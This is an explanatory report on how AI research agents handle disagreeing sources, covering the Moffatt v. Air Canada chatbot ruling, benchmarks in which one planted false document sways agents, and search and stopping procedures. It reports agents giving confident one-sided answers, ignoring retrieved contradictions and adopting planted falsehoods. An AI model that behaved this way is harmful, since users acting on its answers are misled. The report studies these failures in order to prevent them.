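# How AI research and compliance agents should handle authoritative sources that disagree

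## Sources, authority and what the agent has to report

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads pages and writes a cited answer with little human help. People use such agents for financial analysis, due diligence and compliance work, which means finding out what rules apply to an organisation and whether it follows them. These questions often have more than one reputable source, and the sources can disagree. An agency's guide may give a different deadline from the statute it explains, and two databases may give different revenues for the same company and year. How an agent should handle a disagreement depends on the kind of source it is reading and on whether it detected the disagreement.

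A small claim in British Columbia concerned an airline chatbot that contradicted another page of the airline's website. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day in Ontario, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. According to its chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the airline's policy, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid the full fare in both directions, applied within a week and got no refund.

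In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's reply and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the other page, but Rivers found that it had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against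 another.

The tribunal never saw a third text, the tariff that holds Air Canada's contract with passengers. Air Canada relied on the tariff's terms but filed only its own description of them, which Rivers would not accept in place of the contract itself. The award rests on the misleading reply, so the decision does not settle what the tariff provided.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have had little in common with a present-day research agent. The tribunal's leniency towards Moffatt also does not apply to a research agent, because someone who puts the question to an agent is asking it to compare different parts of the airline's website, which a customer need not do.

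### How a research agent works, and where it loses a disagreement

Research agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler technique in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question, not from memory alone. In basic RAG, a program fetches the documents and the model writes directly from them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contrasts this with an agent that chooses at every step whether to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise, and that carries its plan and accumulated evidence forward. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the agent's tools to three. One sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short excerpts, another fetches the full text of a page, and the third stops the search so that the agent can write. Commercial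 products run the same loop behind a friendlier interface. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome, reviews a proposed plan, can interrupt the research while it runs, and receives a structured report with citations or source links.

The wording of a question or the search settings can hide a disagreement between sources before the agent starts searching. Suppose a traveller asks how many days they have after a trip to claim a bereavement refund. The question assumes that travellers can claim after the trip, and an agent that plans its research on that assumption will write queries that match the chatbot's rule better than the web page's. ChatGPT's settings let users limit deep research to a list of sites. This is sensible when the list includes the official text, but it also excludes any dissenting source the user did not think of.

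Search rankings can also affect which sources an agent reads. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on how the AI company of that name built its research system, Willison (2025) quotes the company's engineers on a problem found by human testers. Early versions consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines) over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Without a correction like this, an agent may never open the page that would have contradicted its answer.

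Yu and colleagues describe two ways an agent can fail to use a source it has found. One is "surface-level skimming", in which the agent works from the search engine's excerpts without opening the pages, and the other is "observation neglect", in which it retrieves the relevant passage but doesn't use it. Skimming is especially likely to miss exceptions, because an excerpt may show the general promise of a reduced fare and cut off before the sentence that excludes completed trips.

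An agent can satisfy its stopping rule after finding only one side of a disagreement. The instructions printed in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) give an agent six rounds of research unless the user asks for another number. Those in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tell the agent to answer once it is confident that it has collected all the necessary information. The confidence rule is perhaps riskier, because a clear and unopposed answer produces confidence. Models also differ greatly in when they stop. Yu and colleagues gave two models the same search and fetch tools and the same 100 tasks from the XBench-DS benchmark, and had a third model classify the faults. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 tasks and MiroThinker-30B on one. Both models are now old, so the gap between them matters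 more than either figure.

Information is also lost in the last stages, when agents hand over their findings and write the report. In many systems, subordinate agents read the sources and a lead agent plans and writes from their summaries. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the result to a game of telephone. In the three open-source systems they examined, components that summarised a single document made mistakes in under 1% to about 15% of sampled sentences. A component that summarised all the documents returned for a query made mistakes in 62%.

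In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed particular contradictions through this process. They took 11 due-diligence tasks, in which an agent reads a folder of documents and reports the warning signs, and changed some figures so that the documents contradicted one another in 73 places. Three models did each task twice under each of three arrangements. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint of the planted conflicts.

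| Arrangement | Both figures read | Both figures reached the lead agent | Conflict flagged in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead agent may delegate | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead agent must delegate all reading | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When the lead agent had to delegate, the system found the most evidence but reported the fewest conflicts. One reason is that a worker who sees only one revenue figure in its share of the documents has no reason to think it remarkable, and leaves it out of the summary. Handover does not explain every omission, because a lone agent with both figures in its own record still left most of the conflicts unmentioned. The study covers only numerical conflicts. Compulsory delegation also changed who read the documents, which documents they read, and what the lead agent could open, so the study provides stronger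 evidence of where conflicts are lost than of why.

### Claims, sources and authority

In this report, a claim is a statement specific enough to be true or false, for example that a named airline accepts refund requests for 90 days after a ticket is issued. A source is a text, record or person that someone takes a claim from. A primary source, such as a statute, a flight log or a witness's letter, comes directly from the act or event in question. A secondary source, such as a textbook or a news report, is based on other sources.

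Authority and reliability are easy to confuse. Authority is the standing that makes a source's text binding or official, while reliability is how often its statements on a given kind of question are correct. A government department's web page has some authority even if nobody has updated it in a year, and an enthusiast's website with no official standing may be right about railway timetables nearly every time. When OpenAI launched its agent, it conceded in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the system might have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Telling the two apart would not have been enough in Moffatt's case, because the chatbot and the web page were both official airline sources, and a rule such as "prefer the official source" could not have chosen between them.

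What could have chosen between them, on the contractual question at least, was the tariff. It was potentially a controlling source, one whose text settles the matter by law or by definition. The chatbot's reply and the web page were, on that question, reporting sources: they described a rule that they did not create. (An airline can of course bind itself in other ways, and the tribunal made this one pay for its chatbot's description.)

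Archivists have long drawn a similar line. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *dispositive record* distinguishes dispositive records, which carry out an action, from probative records, which prove that an action took place. In *Diplomatics*, a 1990 article named after the study of how documents come into being, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti gives the example of Charles II of England. Officials did many things in the King's name that he opposed or knew nothing about. Historians can establish this from other sources, and it is worth knowing, but it has no bearing on the legal effect those acts had at the time. Historical and legal truth belong to different logical categories, so it is unsafe to infer one directly from the other, and Duranti ranks neither above the other.

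The same document can be controlling for one question and only a report for another, as the *Moffatt* decision shows. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. The decision lists the two tickets at $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but gives their total as $1,630.36. It also overstates the outbound bereavement fare by $10. On the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. The decision is still controlling on the damages the tribunal ordered, which were $650.88, but it is only a report of what the two tickets cost together, and the total it gives is wrong.

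This is why counting sources works in some cases and not in others. If nine web pages give a plane's actual departure time as 14:10 and one gives 14:40, the nine are evidence for 14:10, provided that they did not all copy the same page, because each independent observer had some chance of getting the time right. But if nine web pages give 30 days for an appeal and the statute in force gives 21, the period is 21 days, however many pages disagree, because the statute sets the period. The pages' agreement is still a reason for the agent to check that it has the current version of the statute and the right section.

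### The failure

The failure studied here occurs when an agent gives a confident, cited answer based on one source without telling the reader that another relevant source contradicts it. The agent may have read the contradicting source and left it out, or may have missed it when a reasonable further search would have found it.

In a one-sided answer, the link works and the page supports the sentence. Unlike an invented citation, it can't be exposed by opening the link and finding that the page does not exist or does not contain the claim. It also differs from a search that finds no evidence, which the agent can simply report. Hirsch and colleagues sort research agents' mistakes into four types: statements unsupported by the agent's inputs, reliance on uncited material, missing citations and incomplete citations. The scheme is useful for its purpose, but a report that faithfully cites the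 chatbot's rule and omits the web page's could pass all four tests. Readers would struggle to notice the omission because, as *DRNOISE* (2026) observes of financial and regulatory work, users act on an agent's conclusion without re-reading every source.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, give this failure its own category, "conflict missed". They audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 32 of them (12.5%), the agent had retrieved conflicting evidence and not acknowledged it. That figure is probably low, because the audit stopped at the first fault in each answer, and 112 answers failed on citations or on the independence of their sources before they could be checked for conflict. Among the 144 that were checked,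 the rate was 22%. The audit also couldn't detect conflicts with pages that the search hadn't returned. Since all these answers had passed the automatic check, an agent can give a correct answer and still fail to warn the reader that the matter is in dispute.

In practice, this failure usually occurs alongside others. Yu and colleagues had a model judge 100 reports from each of two research systems, and it found neglected contradictions or over-reliance on one source in 10 reports from one system and 23 from the other. This was the only fault in just three of those 33 reports. The rest also contained unsupported content, drifted from the user's request, or both. Fixing a system's citations will not necessarily fix how it handles contradictions.

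### The order of work

An agent should keep searching after it finds the first clear answer, because it cannot weigh a source it hasn't found. *DRNOISE* and similar experiments measure how often agents fail to do this. When sources disagree, the agent should work out why before choosing between them. Many disagreements are apparent conflicts, which disappear once the date, scope, definition or unit is clear, and an agent that picks a side in one of these discards a true statement. The agent does need to choose in a real conflict, where two statements about the same thing, time, place and definition cannot both be true.

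How the agent should choose between sources depends on what kind they are. When sources report facts, it has to estimate how reliable each one is, partly from the pattern of agreement among them, and discount agreement that comes from copying. On a question of law, it has to find the controlling text, apply the order of rank where several legal texts compete, and check any summary against the law itself. In both cases, it has to allow for the possibility that someone planted or forged a document. If it cannot resolve a disagreement, it should either disclose it, telling the reader that the sources disagree, what each one states and why it preferred one, or escalate it to a responsible person along with the evidence. Whoever deploys the agent needs tests that show whether it does these things, because checking its final answers will not show that.

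To answer Moffatt's question, an agent would only have had to go from the chatbot's reply to the page it linked to and, from that page, to the tariff. If the agent couldn't access the tariff, it should have said so, given both rules, and advised Moffatt to ask the airline in writing before paying the full fare.

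## Searching past the first clear answer

*DRNOISE*, published in July 2026, measured what happens when the first clear answer an agent finds is wrong but its search tool can still find the records that would disprove it. Adding one false document to the collection turned most of the models' correct answers into wrong ones.

### One false document among true records

The benchmark has 100 tasks. Each has a question with one correct answer and two chains of records, either of which is enough to work out the answer. The records look like ordinary office paperwork, such as ledgers, rosters, supplier memos and compliance logs. No single record states the answer, so the agent has to combine several, for example by matching codes to names, comparing dates or adding up costs. The records are stored among a large collection of other documents.

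The agent does each task twice. The first time, the collection holds the background documents and both chains. The second time, it also holds one short, ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer outright. Nothing else changes, and the true records are as easy to search for as before.

One task asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. The correct answer is Brindle Components, and two chains of records lead to it. The first starts with a vendor directory that gives each supplier a code (Brindle is V-73, Orison Fabrication is V-18). Other records in that chain show when each certificate expires, which supplier each shipment belonged to, and when each shipment was due and arrived. The second chain uses the code under which the accounts department pays Brindle, AC-204, and records of punctuality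 at the gate. The false document is a trade-press review that names Orison as the supplier that met both conditions.

Disproving a wrong answer can take much less work than finding the right one. An agent needs only one lapsed certificate or one late delivery to rule out Orison, but to establish that the answer is Brindle, it has to match the codes, check the certificate, confirm that it has found all of Brindle's March shipments and that each arrived on time, and rule out the other suppliers.

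Five models attempted the tasks in the same simple agent, which had one search tool, saw short excerpts from the top five results, and could run for up to 100 rounds. The deference rate in the table is how often the agent adopted the false answer when the misleading document was present, counting only questions it had answered correctly without that document. All figures are averages of three runs.

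| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Fall in points | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

The four strong models lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only seven, but it gave few correct answers even without the false document. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without the false document but differed widely in accuracy with it, so a buyer could not have learned which was safer from a test on a clean collection. The drop also doesn't depend on one agent design, since GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% in MiroFlow, a different research agent.

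Ten of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, and any wrong answer on those counts as deference. These ten tasks do not explain the result, because the deference rate on the other 90 was at least 87% in the single GPT-5.4 run that the paper analyses in detail.

In that run, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record on every task, with or without the false document. With it, however, the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks on which the agent retrieved a complete chain fell from 45 to 16. The agent often didn't need a complete chain to answer correctly, since without the false document it got 81 tasks right but retrieved a complete chain on only 45. Still, it had a complete chain on only ten of the 68 tasks where it switched from the right answer to the false one.

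More searching would not have prevented every failure. *DRNOISE* describes three of GPT-5.4's failed runs in detail. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, when the records it had retrieved were compatible with both the true answer and the false one. In another, the question required a branch whose battery storage was online in June, and the agent named Brookmere although it had retrieved a registry entry that listed Brookmere's battery as under maintenance. In the third, another supplier question, the agent searched nine times with the false document present and five times without it. By the seventh search it had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a shipment from Rook Machining due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The late delivery came up again in the ninth search, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. The last two runs are clear cases of what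 Yu and colleagues call observation neglect, although three hand-picked runs can't show how common each kind of failure is.

### What helped

The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-5.4 and compared each with the same baseline run, in which the agent answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly with the false document present.

| Change | Correct out of 100 | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
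| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| One chain replaced by a report stating the right answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied at once, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction was for the agent to make sure the documents it had retrieved supported its answer, and to keep searching "rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". The wording may partly explain why this instruction was weak. The false document does support the false answer, so an agent can follow the first half of the instruction by rereading that document.

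The two specific instructions worked far better, but they aren't a fair test of a defence, because both warn the agent about summaries and tell it to follow the underlying records if the two conflict. In this benchmark the planted summary is always false and the records are always true, so an agent could score well by ignoring summaries. Outside the benchmark, an agent doesn't know in advance which kind of document is wrong. A ledger can contain a mistake that a later summary corrects. A fair test would include cases where the summary is right and the records are wrong, and count how many right answers the agent lost by following the instruction. The two results do show that GPT-5.4 could use the records when it had a reason to look for them.

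The last row of the table supports this. When GPT-5.4 was given every record and didn't have to search, it got 91 tasks right even though the false document was included. These 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the false answer. The difficulty was mostly in gathering the records and continuing to search, and much less in reasoning about them. The report that stated the right answer outright helped for a related reason, because the false document was no longer the only one that answered the question in a sentence. Even so, the agent chose the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

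The deference rate was similar when the false document appeared as an official audit report (82.7%) and as a trade review (84.0%), but it fell to 54.3% when the document appeared as an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also worded more hesitantly, so its tone may explain some of the drop.

Apparent authority made more difference in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, where agents searched both the live web and a set of false documents. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents appeared to come from a prominent institution and in 8% when they appeared to come from an obscure one. Neither experiment gives an agent reason to trust a document because it looks official. Being suspicious of forum posts gives an agent some protection, but not against the same false claim presented as an audit or a scientific paper.

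### Why a larger budget does not fix early stopping

Every agent in the main experiment was allowed 100 rounds, but GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than five searches when the false document was present. *DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model that shows why an unused budget doesn't protect an agent.

Suppose an agent has read a false claim and must complete *m* steps before it has evidence that disproves it. For Orison, the steps might be to find its vendor code, find the shipments under that code, and find one that arrived late. Before each search, the agent stops with probability at most *s*. If it does search, the search completes a step with probability at least *p*. The paper proves that, with an unlimited budget, the chance of reaching the disproof is at least

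( (1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*) )ᵐ

If an agent has a 10% chance of stopping before each search, and each search has a 50% chance of completing a step, then each time there is a 10% chance that it stops, a 45% chance that it completes a step, and a 45% chance that it searches and gets nowhere. A fruitless search leaves the agent where it was, so its chance of completing a step before it stops is 45 out of 55, or about 82%. Reaching the disproof takes three steps, and 0.82 cubed is about 0.55, so the guaranteed chance of reaching it is about 55%, however large the budget.

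The guarantee falls to 53% with a limit of ten searches and 32% with a limit of five. Raising the limit above ten adds almost nothing, because nearly every run that has not reached the disproof by then has already stopped.

Halving the chance of stopping to 5% would raise the formula's guarantee from 55% to 74%. Going straight to a record that settles the matter, which reduces the number of steps from three to one, would raise it from 55% to 82%. An agent required to keep searching until it found the disproof or completed ten searches would have about a 95% chance of finding it within those ten.

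These percentages illustrate the model and do not predict how a real agent will perform. Nobody has measured *s* or *p* for GPT-5.4, and the guarantee is calculated for the worst agent that fits the assumptions, one that gives the false answer whenever it stops early. The guarantee does not hold if the agent never sends a query that could find the right records. It also covers only whether the agent reaches the disproof, not whether it accepts it. If an agent ignores the disproof one time in five, as GPT-5.4 did with Rook Machining's late delivery, its guaranteed chance of avoiding the false answer falls from 55% to 44%.

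### Newer models and real searches

The models in the experiment are no longer current, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. Related experiments suggest that newer models have part of the problem and that it varies a good deal between models.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced the correct answer in search results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer about half the time, and still did so in 33% to 40% of cases on questions they had answered correctly without searching. This test was harder than the supplier task because the agent could not find the correct answer by reading further down the results. Agents are also often right to trust a search over their own memory, since the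 facts may have changed after their training. In a separate test on six mostly small models, an instruction to verify conflicting results with further searches reduced adoption of wrong answers only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

The most recent evidence comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 1,000 small collections of generated fictional documents. In one experiment, the first page of results held one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the agent could make only three searches or page openings in total. Moving the wrong document from second place to first raised the share of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents received the full text of all the evidence at once, the order made no detectable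 difference for nine of the ten models. This is consistent with GPT-5.4's 91 out of 100 when it was given all the records.

The two models failed in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the document with the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials, but it never gave the wrong answer in those 58. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Requiring the agent to open both documents would probably have helped Opus 5 a lot and GPT-5.6 Sol very little.

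All these collections are artificial. In the supplier task, the records are complete and correct, exactly one document is false, and the agent can see excerpts but can't open a page. On the real web, records are often missing, other pages may state the right answer outright, and someone may have planted a false claim that many pages then copied from one another. A deference rate of 80% applies only when the first clear answer is wrong, and it doesn't measure how often that happens. The agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* had access to the live web, which could contradict the false document, but one such document still raised their average rate of false conclusions from 0% to 54.7% across six combinations of agent and model.

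### A search procedure

An agent should decide what would settle the question before it starts to search, because what it finds early influences the rest of its work. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) traces this influence through an agent's later queries, its choice of documents and its decision to stop. The certificate register and the delivery log would settle the supplier question. The statute in force on the relevant date would settle an appeal deadline, and the audited accounts may settle a company's revenue. Naming the record first also reduces the number of steps needed to reach a disproof. In the worked example, this reduction raised the guarantee from 55% to as much as 82%.

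The agent should write down the exact terms of the question, including the date and any definitions. Otherwise it may mistake a true statement about something slightly different for an answer. For example, a report that Orison held a valid certificate in March 2023 could be correct but wouldn't answer a question about another date. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that search agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, and by up to 17.3, when accurate documents that answered a slightly different question were added.

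Next, the agent should search by name for the record that would settle the question and read the relevant part in full. If it can't find the record, it should tell the reader that it couldn't and that the answer rests on a summary.

The agent should then search for the opposing answer, which requires different queries from the ones that produced the first. A search for "Orison Fabrication March supplier review" will mostly return the review. A search for late deliveries in March, or for certificates that expired before 31 March, could return a record that rules Orison out. Leaving Orison's name out of some queries could also bring up the other suppliers.

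Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments shows how much the wording of a request can matter. The user mentioned a wrong answer as a guess and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, and because the search tool matched keywords, the name alone would have pulled in pages that agreed with the guess. The model became 55.5 points less likely to retrieve any document that supported the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Opus 5 lost no measurable accuracy when given the same kind of guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same habit outside web search, in tasks where a model has to choose which evidence to test its hypothesis on.

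Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence has had mixed results. When Xiao and Yu added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading answer, accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, and it would be sensible to test the instruction on the model being used before relying on it.

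Giving the job to a separate agent may work better, because that agent has not spent its search building a case for the answer. In Dou, Luo and colleagues' *FALCA* (2026), one agent searches for and proposes candidate answers, while others start afresh and try to refute them. Each refuting agent reports whether the candidate should be rejected, has survived or remains uncertain, which conditions it fails, and what to search for next. In one task, the searching agent had settled on Alibaba. The refuting agent found that the company's listing year, its finance chief's background and an appointment date did not fit, and the searching agent moved on to VNET, the correct answer.

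Across five search benchmarks, this arrangement raised a small model's average score from 51.8 to 55.5 without any training. More than half of that gain came from a benchmark that asks for long lists of facts, where there is less to refute, so it is weak evidence that the refuting itself helps. After training on the whole routine, the model scored 64.7, while a version without the refuting agents scored 52.8, which is much stronger evidence. The five benchmarks contain no planted false documents, so these results don't show how the system would handle one.

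Whoever deploys the agent should also set a stopping rule in advance, because agents are poor judges of when they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites one study, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, and another in which models relied on superficial signs such as the number of turns taken.

Enforcing the rule in the software around the model is better than stating it in the prompt. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compares the two and finds that when the rule was in the prompt, agents' decisions to stop depended only partly on the evidence. When the prompt included a budget, agents stopped at the deadline. When it included permission to answer, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier whether or not the evidence was good.

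*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes software that scores how much useful information each search adds and ends the search after a fixed number of low-scoring results in a row. If the agent tries to answer while more evidence would still help, the software makes it search once more. Used alone, this rule could let an agent finish early by rewording the same query, because the repeated results would score low. The count of low-scoring results should therefore begin only after the agent has looked for the record that would settle the question and for the opposing answer.

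A reasonable rule for compliance work might let the agent finish once it has read the record that would settle the question or noted that it couldn't find it, has made at least two searches designed to disprove its answer, and has found no new candidate answers or conflicts in its last three searches. These numbers are a judgement, and nobody has tested this exact combination. The number of searches should also have an upper limit, and an agent that reaches it should report the question as unresolved.

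The count should restart whenever a new answer turns up, even if the report is nearly finished, because otherwise the agent has no time to find sources that contradict the late answer. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the false documents before starting research, and in 85.5% when they saw them just before writing.

Finally, before it writes, the agent should compare its answer with every relevant record it has retrieved. This step would have caught Rook Machining's late delivery. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs a version of this check throughout the research. The program records which evidence supports each claim, holds back any conclusion while the evidence on it conflicts, and withdraws a conclusion, along with whatever depends on it, if later evidence undermines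 it. The share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned was 59.1% lower with the program than for the same agent without it. Agents using the program also recovered slightly more of the findings that the benchmarks tested for.

On the supplier question, an agent that followed this procedure would read the trade review and treat Orison as a candidate. It would look up Orison's code in the vendor directory, search for certificates and deliveries under that code, V-18, and find the record that rules Orison out. It would still have to establish that Brindle qualifies. If it ran out of budget at that point, it could at least report that the review's answer was wrong and that it had not yet established the right one.

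### What the extra searching costs

Some of these checks take little extra computation. Abaskohi and colleagues report that theirs added 6.5% to the text the models had to read and 14% to the running time. Longer searches take more computation and bring diminishing returns. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, Dou and colleagues found that half of their agent's correct runs had finished within 20 rounds, 89% within 120, and 93% within 200.

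In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six flagship models 41 questions about a fictional set of financial documents, first with only the documents that held the answers and then with the whole set. With the whole set, each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much, and all six models were less accurate. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the cost rose from about 12 cents to 82 cents. The extra documents were mostly distracting rather than misleading, so these figures cover the cost of finding evidence among many documents but not the cost of trying to disprove an answer once the agent has one.

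Spending several dollars on searches to answer a single question about a filing deadline is trivial compared with the penalty for missing the deadline. The cost matters more to a company that screens suppliers in bulk. At Sánchez's prices, 100,000 correct answers from Fable 5 would cost about $12,000 if the right documents were already picked out and $82,000 if they weren't. Such a company could look up the settling record for every supplier, which is the cheapest part of the procedure, and search for opposing evidence only when it is about to approve or reject a supplier based on a summary.

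## Working out why two sources disagree

An agent that finds two different answers should check whether they answer the same question before deciding which to believe. In December 2026, anyone looking up how many jobs the United States had added in October could find two figures, 165,000 and 144,000, both from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Writing each claim out in full shows why they only appear to conflict.

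### Comparing two claims

For each source, the agent should write down the claim's subject, date, place, definition and unit, then compare them line by line. The first jobs figure comes from *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The second appears in *Jobs Report* (2026), a Money Tracker Daily web page that collects BLS figures automatically.

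| | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Rise in employment over the month | Rise in employment over the month |
| Date described | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Place | United States | United States |
| Definition | Payroll jobs outside farming | Payroll jobs outside farming |
| Unit | Jobs | Jobs |
| Date published | 6 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Figure | 165,000 | 144,000 |

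Only the publication date differs. BLS first estimated the increase in jobs at 165,000 and four weeks later lowered its estimate to 144,000. A reader who wants to know how many jobs the country added needs the later figure, but one who wants to know which figure investors had in mid-November needs the earlier one. The agent therefore has to record both the date each claim describes and the date it was published. The same update cut September's increase from 60,000 jobs to 3,000, so an agent working from an old release would report growth in a month that had almost none.

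Simple arithmetic can catch copying mistakes. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), the revisions removed 78,000 jobs from September and October together. The tracker's two revisions, 57,000 and 21,000, add up to the same number. Both outlets took their figures from BLS, so the match suggests that they copied them correctly, but it isn't evidence that the BLS estimates are right.

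Differences in definition are harder to spot, because two sources can use the same word for different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures employment in two ways every month and explains how they differ in *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*. The household survey covers about 60,000 households and counts people in work, while the payroll survey covers about 121,000 businesses and government agencies and counts jobs. Someone with two payroll jobs counts once in the household survey and twice in the payroll survey, and a self-employed plumber who hasn't set up a company counts only in the household survey.

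BLS also explains how to adjust one count to approximate the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the household survey finds 10,000 employed people in a town and the payroll survey finds 9,500 jobs. The agent would start from the 10,000 and subtract the groups that the payroll survey leaves out: 140 farm workers, 610 self-employed people, 10 unpaid workers in family businesses, 50 people employed in private homes and 90 on unpaid leave. To the remaining 9,100 it would add 430 people who hold more than one job, which gives 9,530 and reduces the gap from 500 to 30.

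The remaining 30 may not be an error. The last step adds some people whose second job is on a farm or in self-employment, which the payroll survey would not count. The two surveys also cover slightly different periods, and BLS says it does not know what effect this has. Both surveys are samples, so both have sampling error. An agent should expect a remainder like this and judge whether the known differences could plausibly explain it.

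The grading instructions in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) require at least two checkable statements about the same fact to score conflict, and otherwise leave the score blank. This is a sensible rule for agents too, since nine pages that don't mention a deadline don't confirm the one that does. Zhao and colleagues used a model to check search agents' answers for missed conflicts, and similarly told it not to count differences in wording or level of detail, or facts that fit together, as conflicts.

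If the two claims still cannot both be true after all this, the conflict is real.

### Stock and flight data in 2011

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) shows how many disagreements between respectable sources come from definitions and dates. The researchers compared websites in two fields where they expected clean data. They collected 16 facts about each of 1,000 stocks from 55 financial sites, an hour after the market closed on every weekday in July 2011. That December they collected six facts a day about each of 1,200 flights from 38 sites run by airlines, airports and other companies. They matched differently named columns by hand, put the numbers into one format and ignored small differences, such as ten minutes in a flight time.

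Even so, on the day they analysed in detail, the stock sites gave more than one value for 83% of the items, with an average of 3.7 values per item. One site, StockSmart, had stopped updating at the beginning of June. Without it, the share of items with a single value rose from 17% to 37%. The flight sites agreed more often, with a single value for 61% of items.

To find out why the values differed, Li and colleagues checked 25 items by hand in each field, 20 chosen at random and the five with the most different values.

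| Cause of the disagreement | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Differing definitions | 46% | 33% |
| Stock symbol matched to another company | 6% | – |
| Stale data | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong unit | one case | – |
| Plain error | 11% | 56% |

Some stock sites gave the dividend for a year and others for a quarter, and sites differed on whether the lowest price of the past 52 weeks included the current day. Most flight sites gave the departure time as when the plane left the gate, but some gave the time it took off. In the one unit error, most sites gave a figure as 76 million and one gave it as 76 billion. The samples are small. Four plain errors made up 11% of the stock cases, which implies about 35 cases in all, so the percentages are only a rough guide even to 2011.

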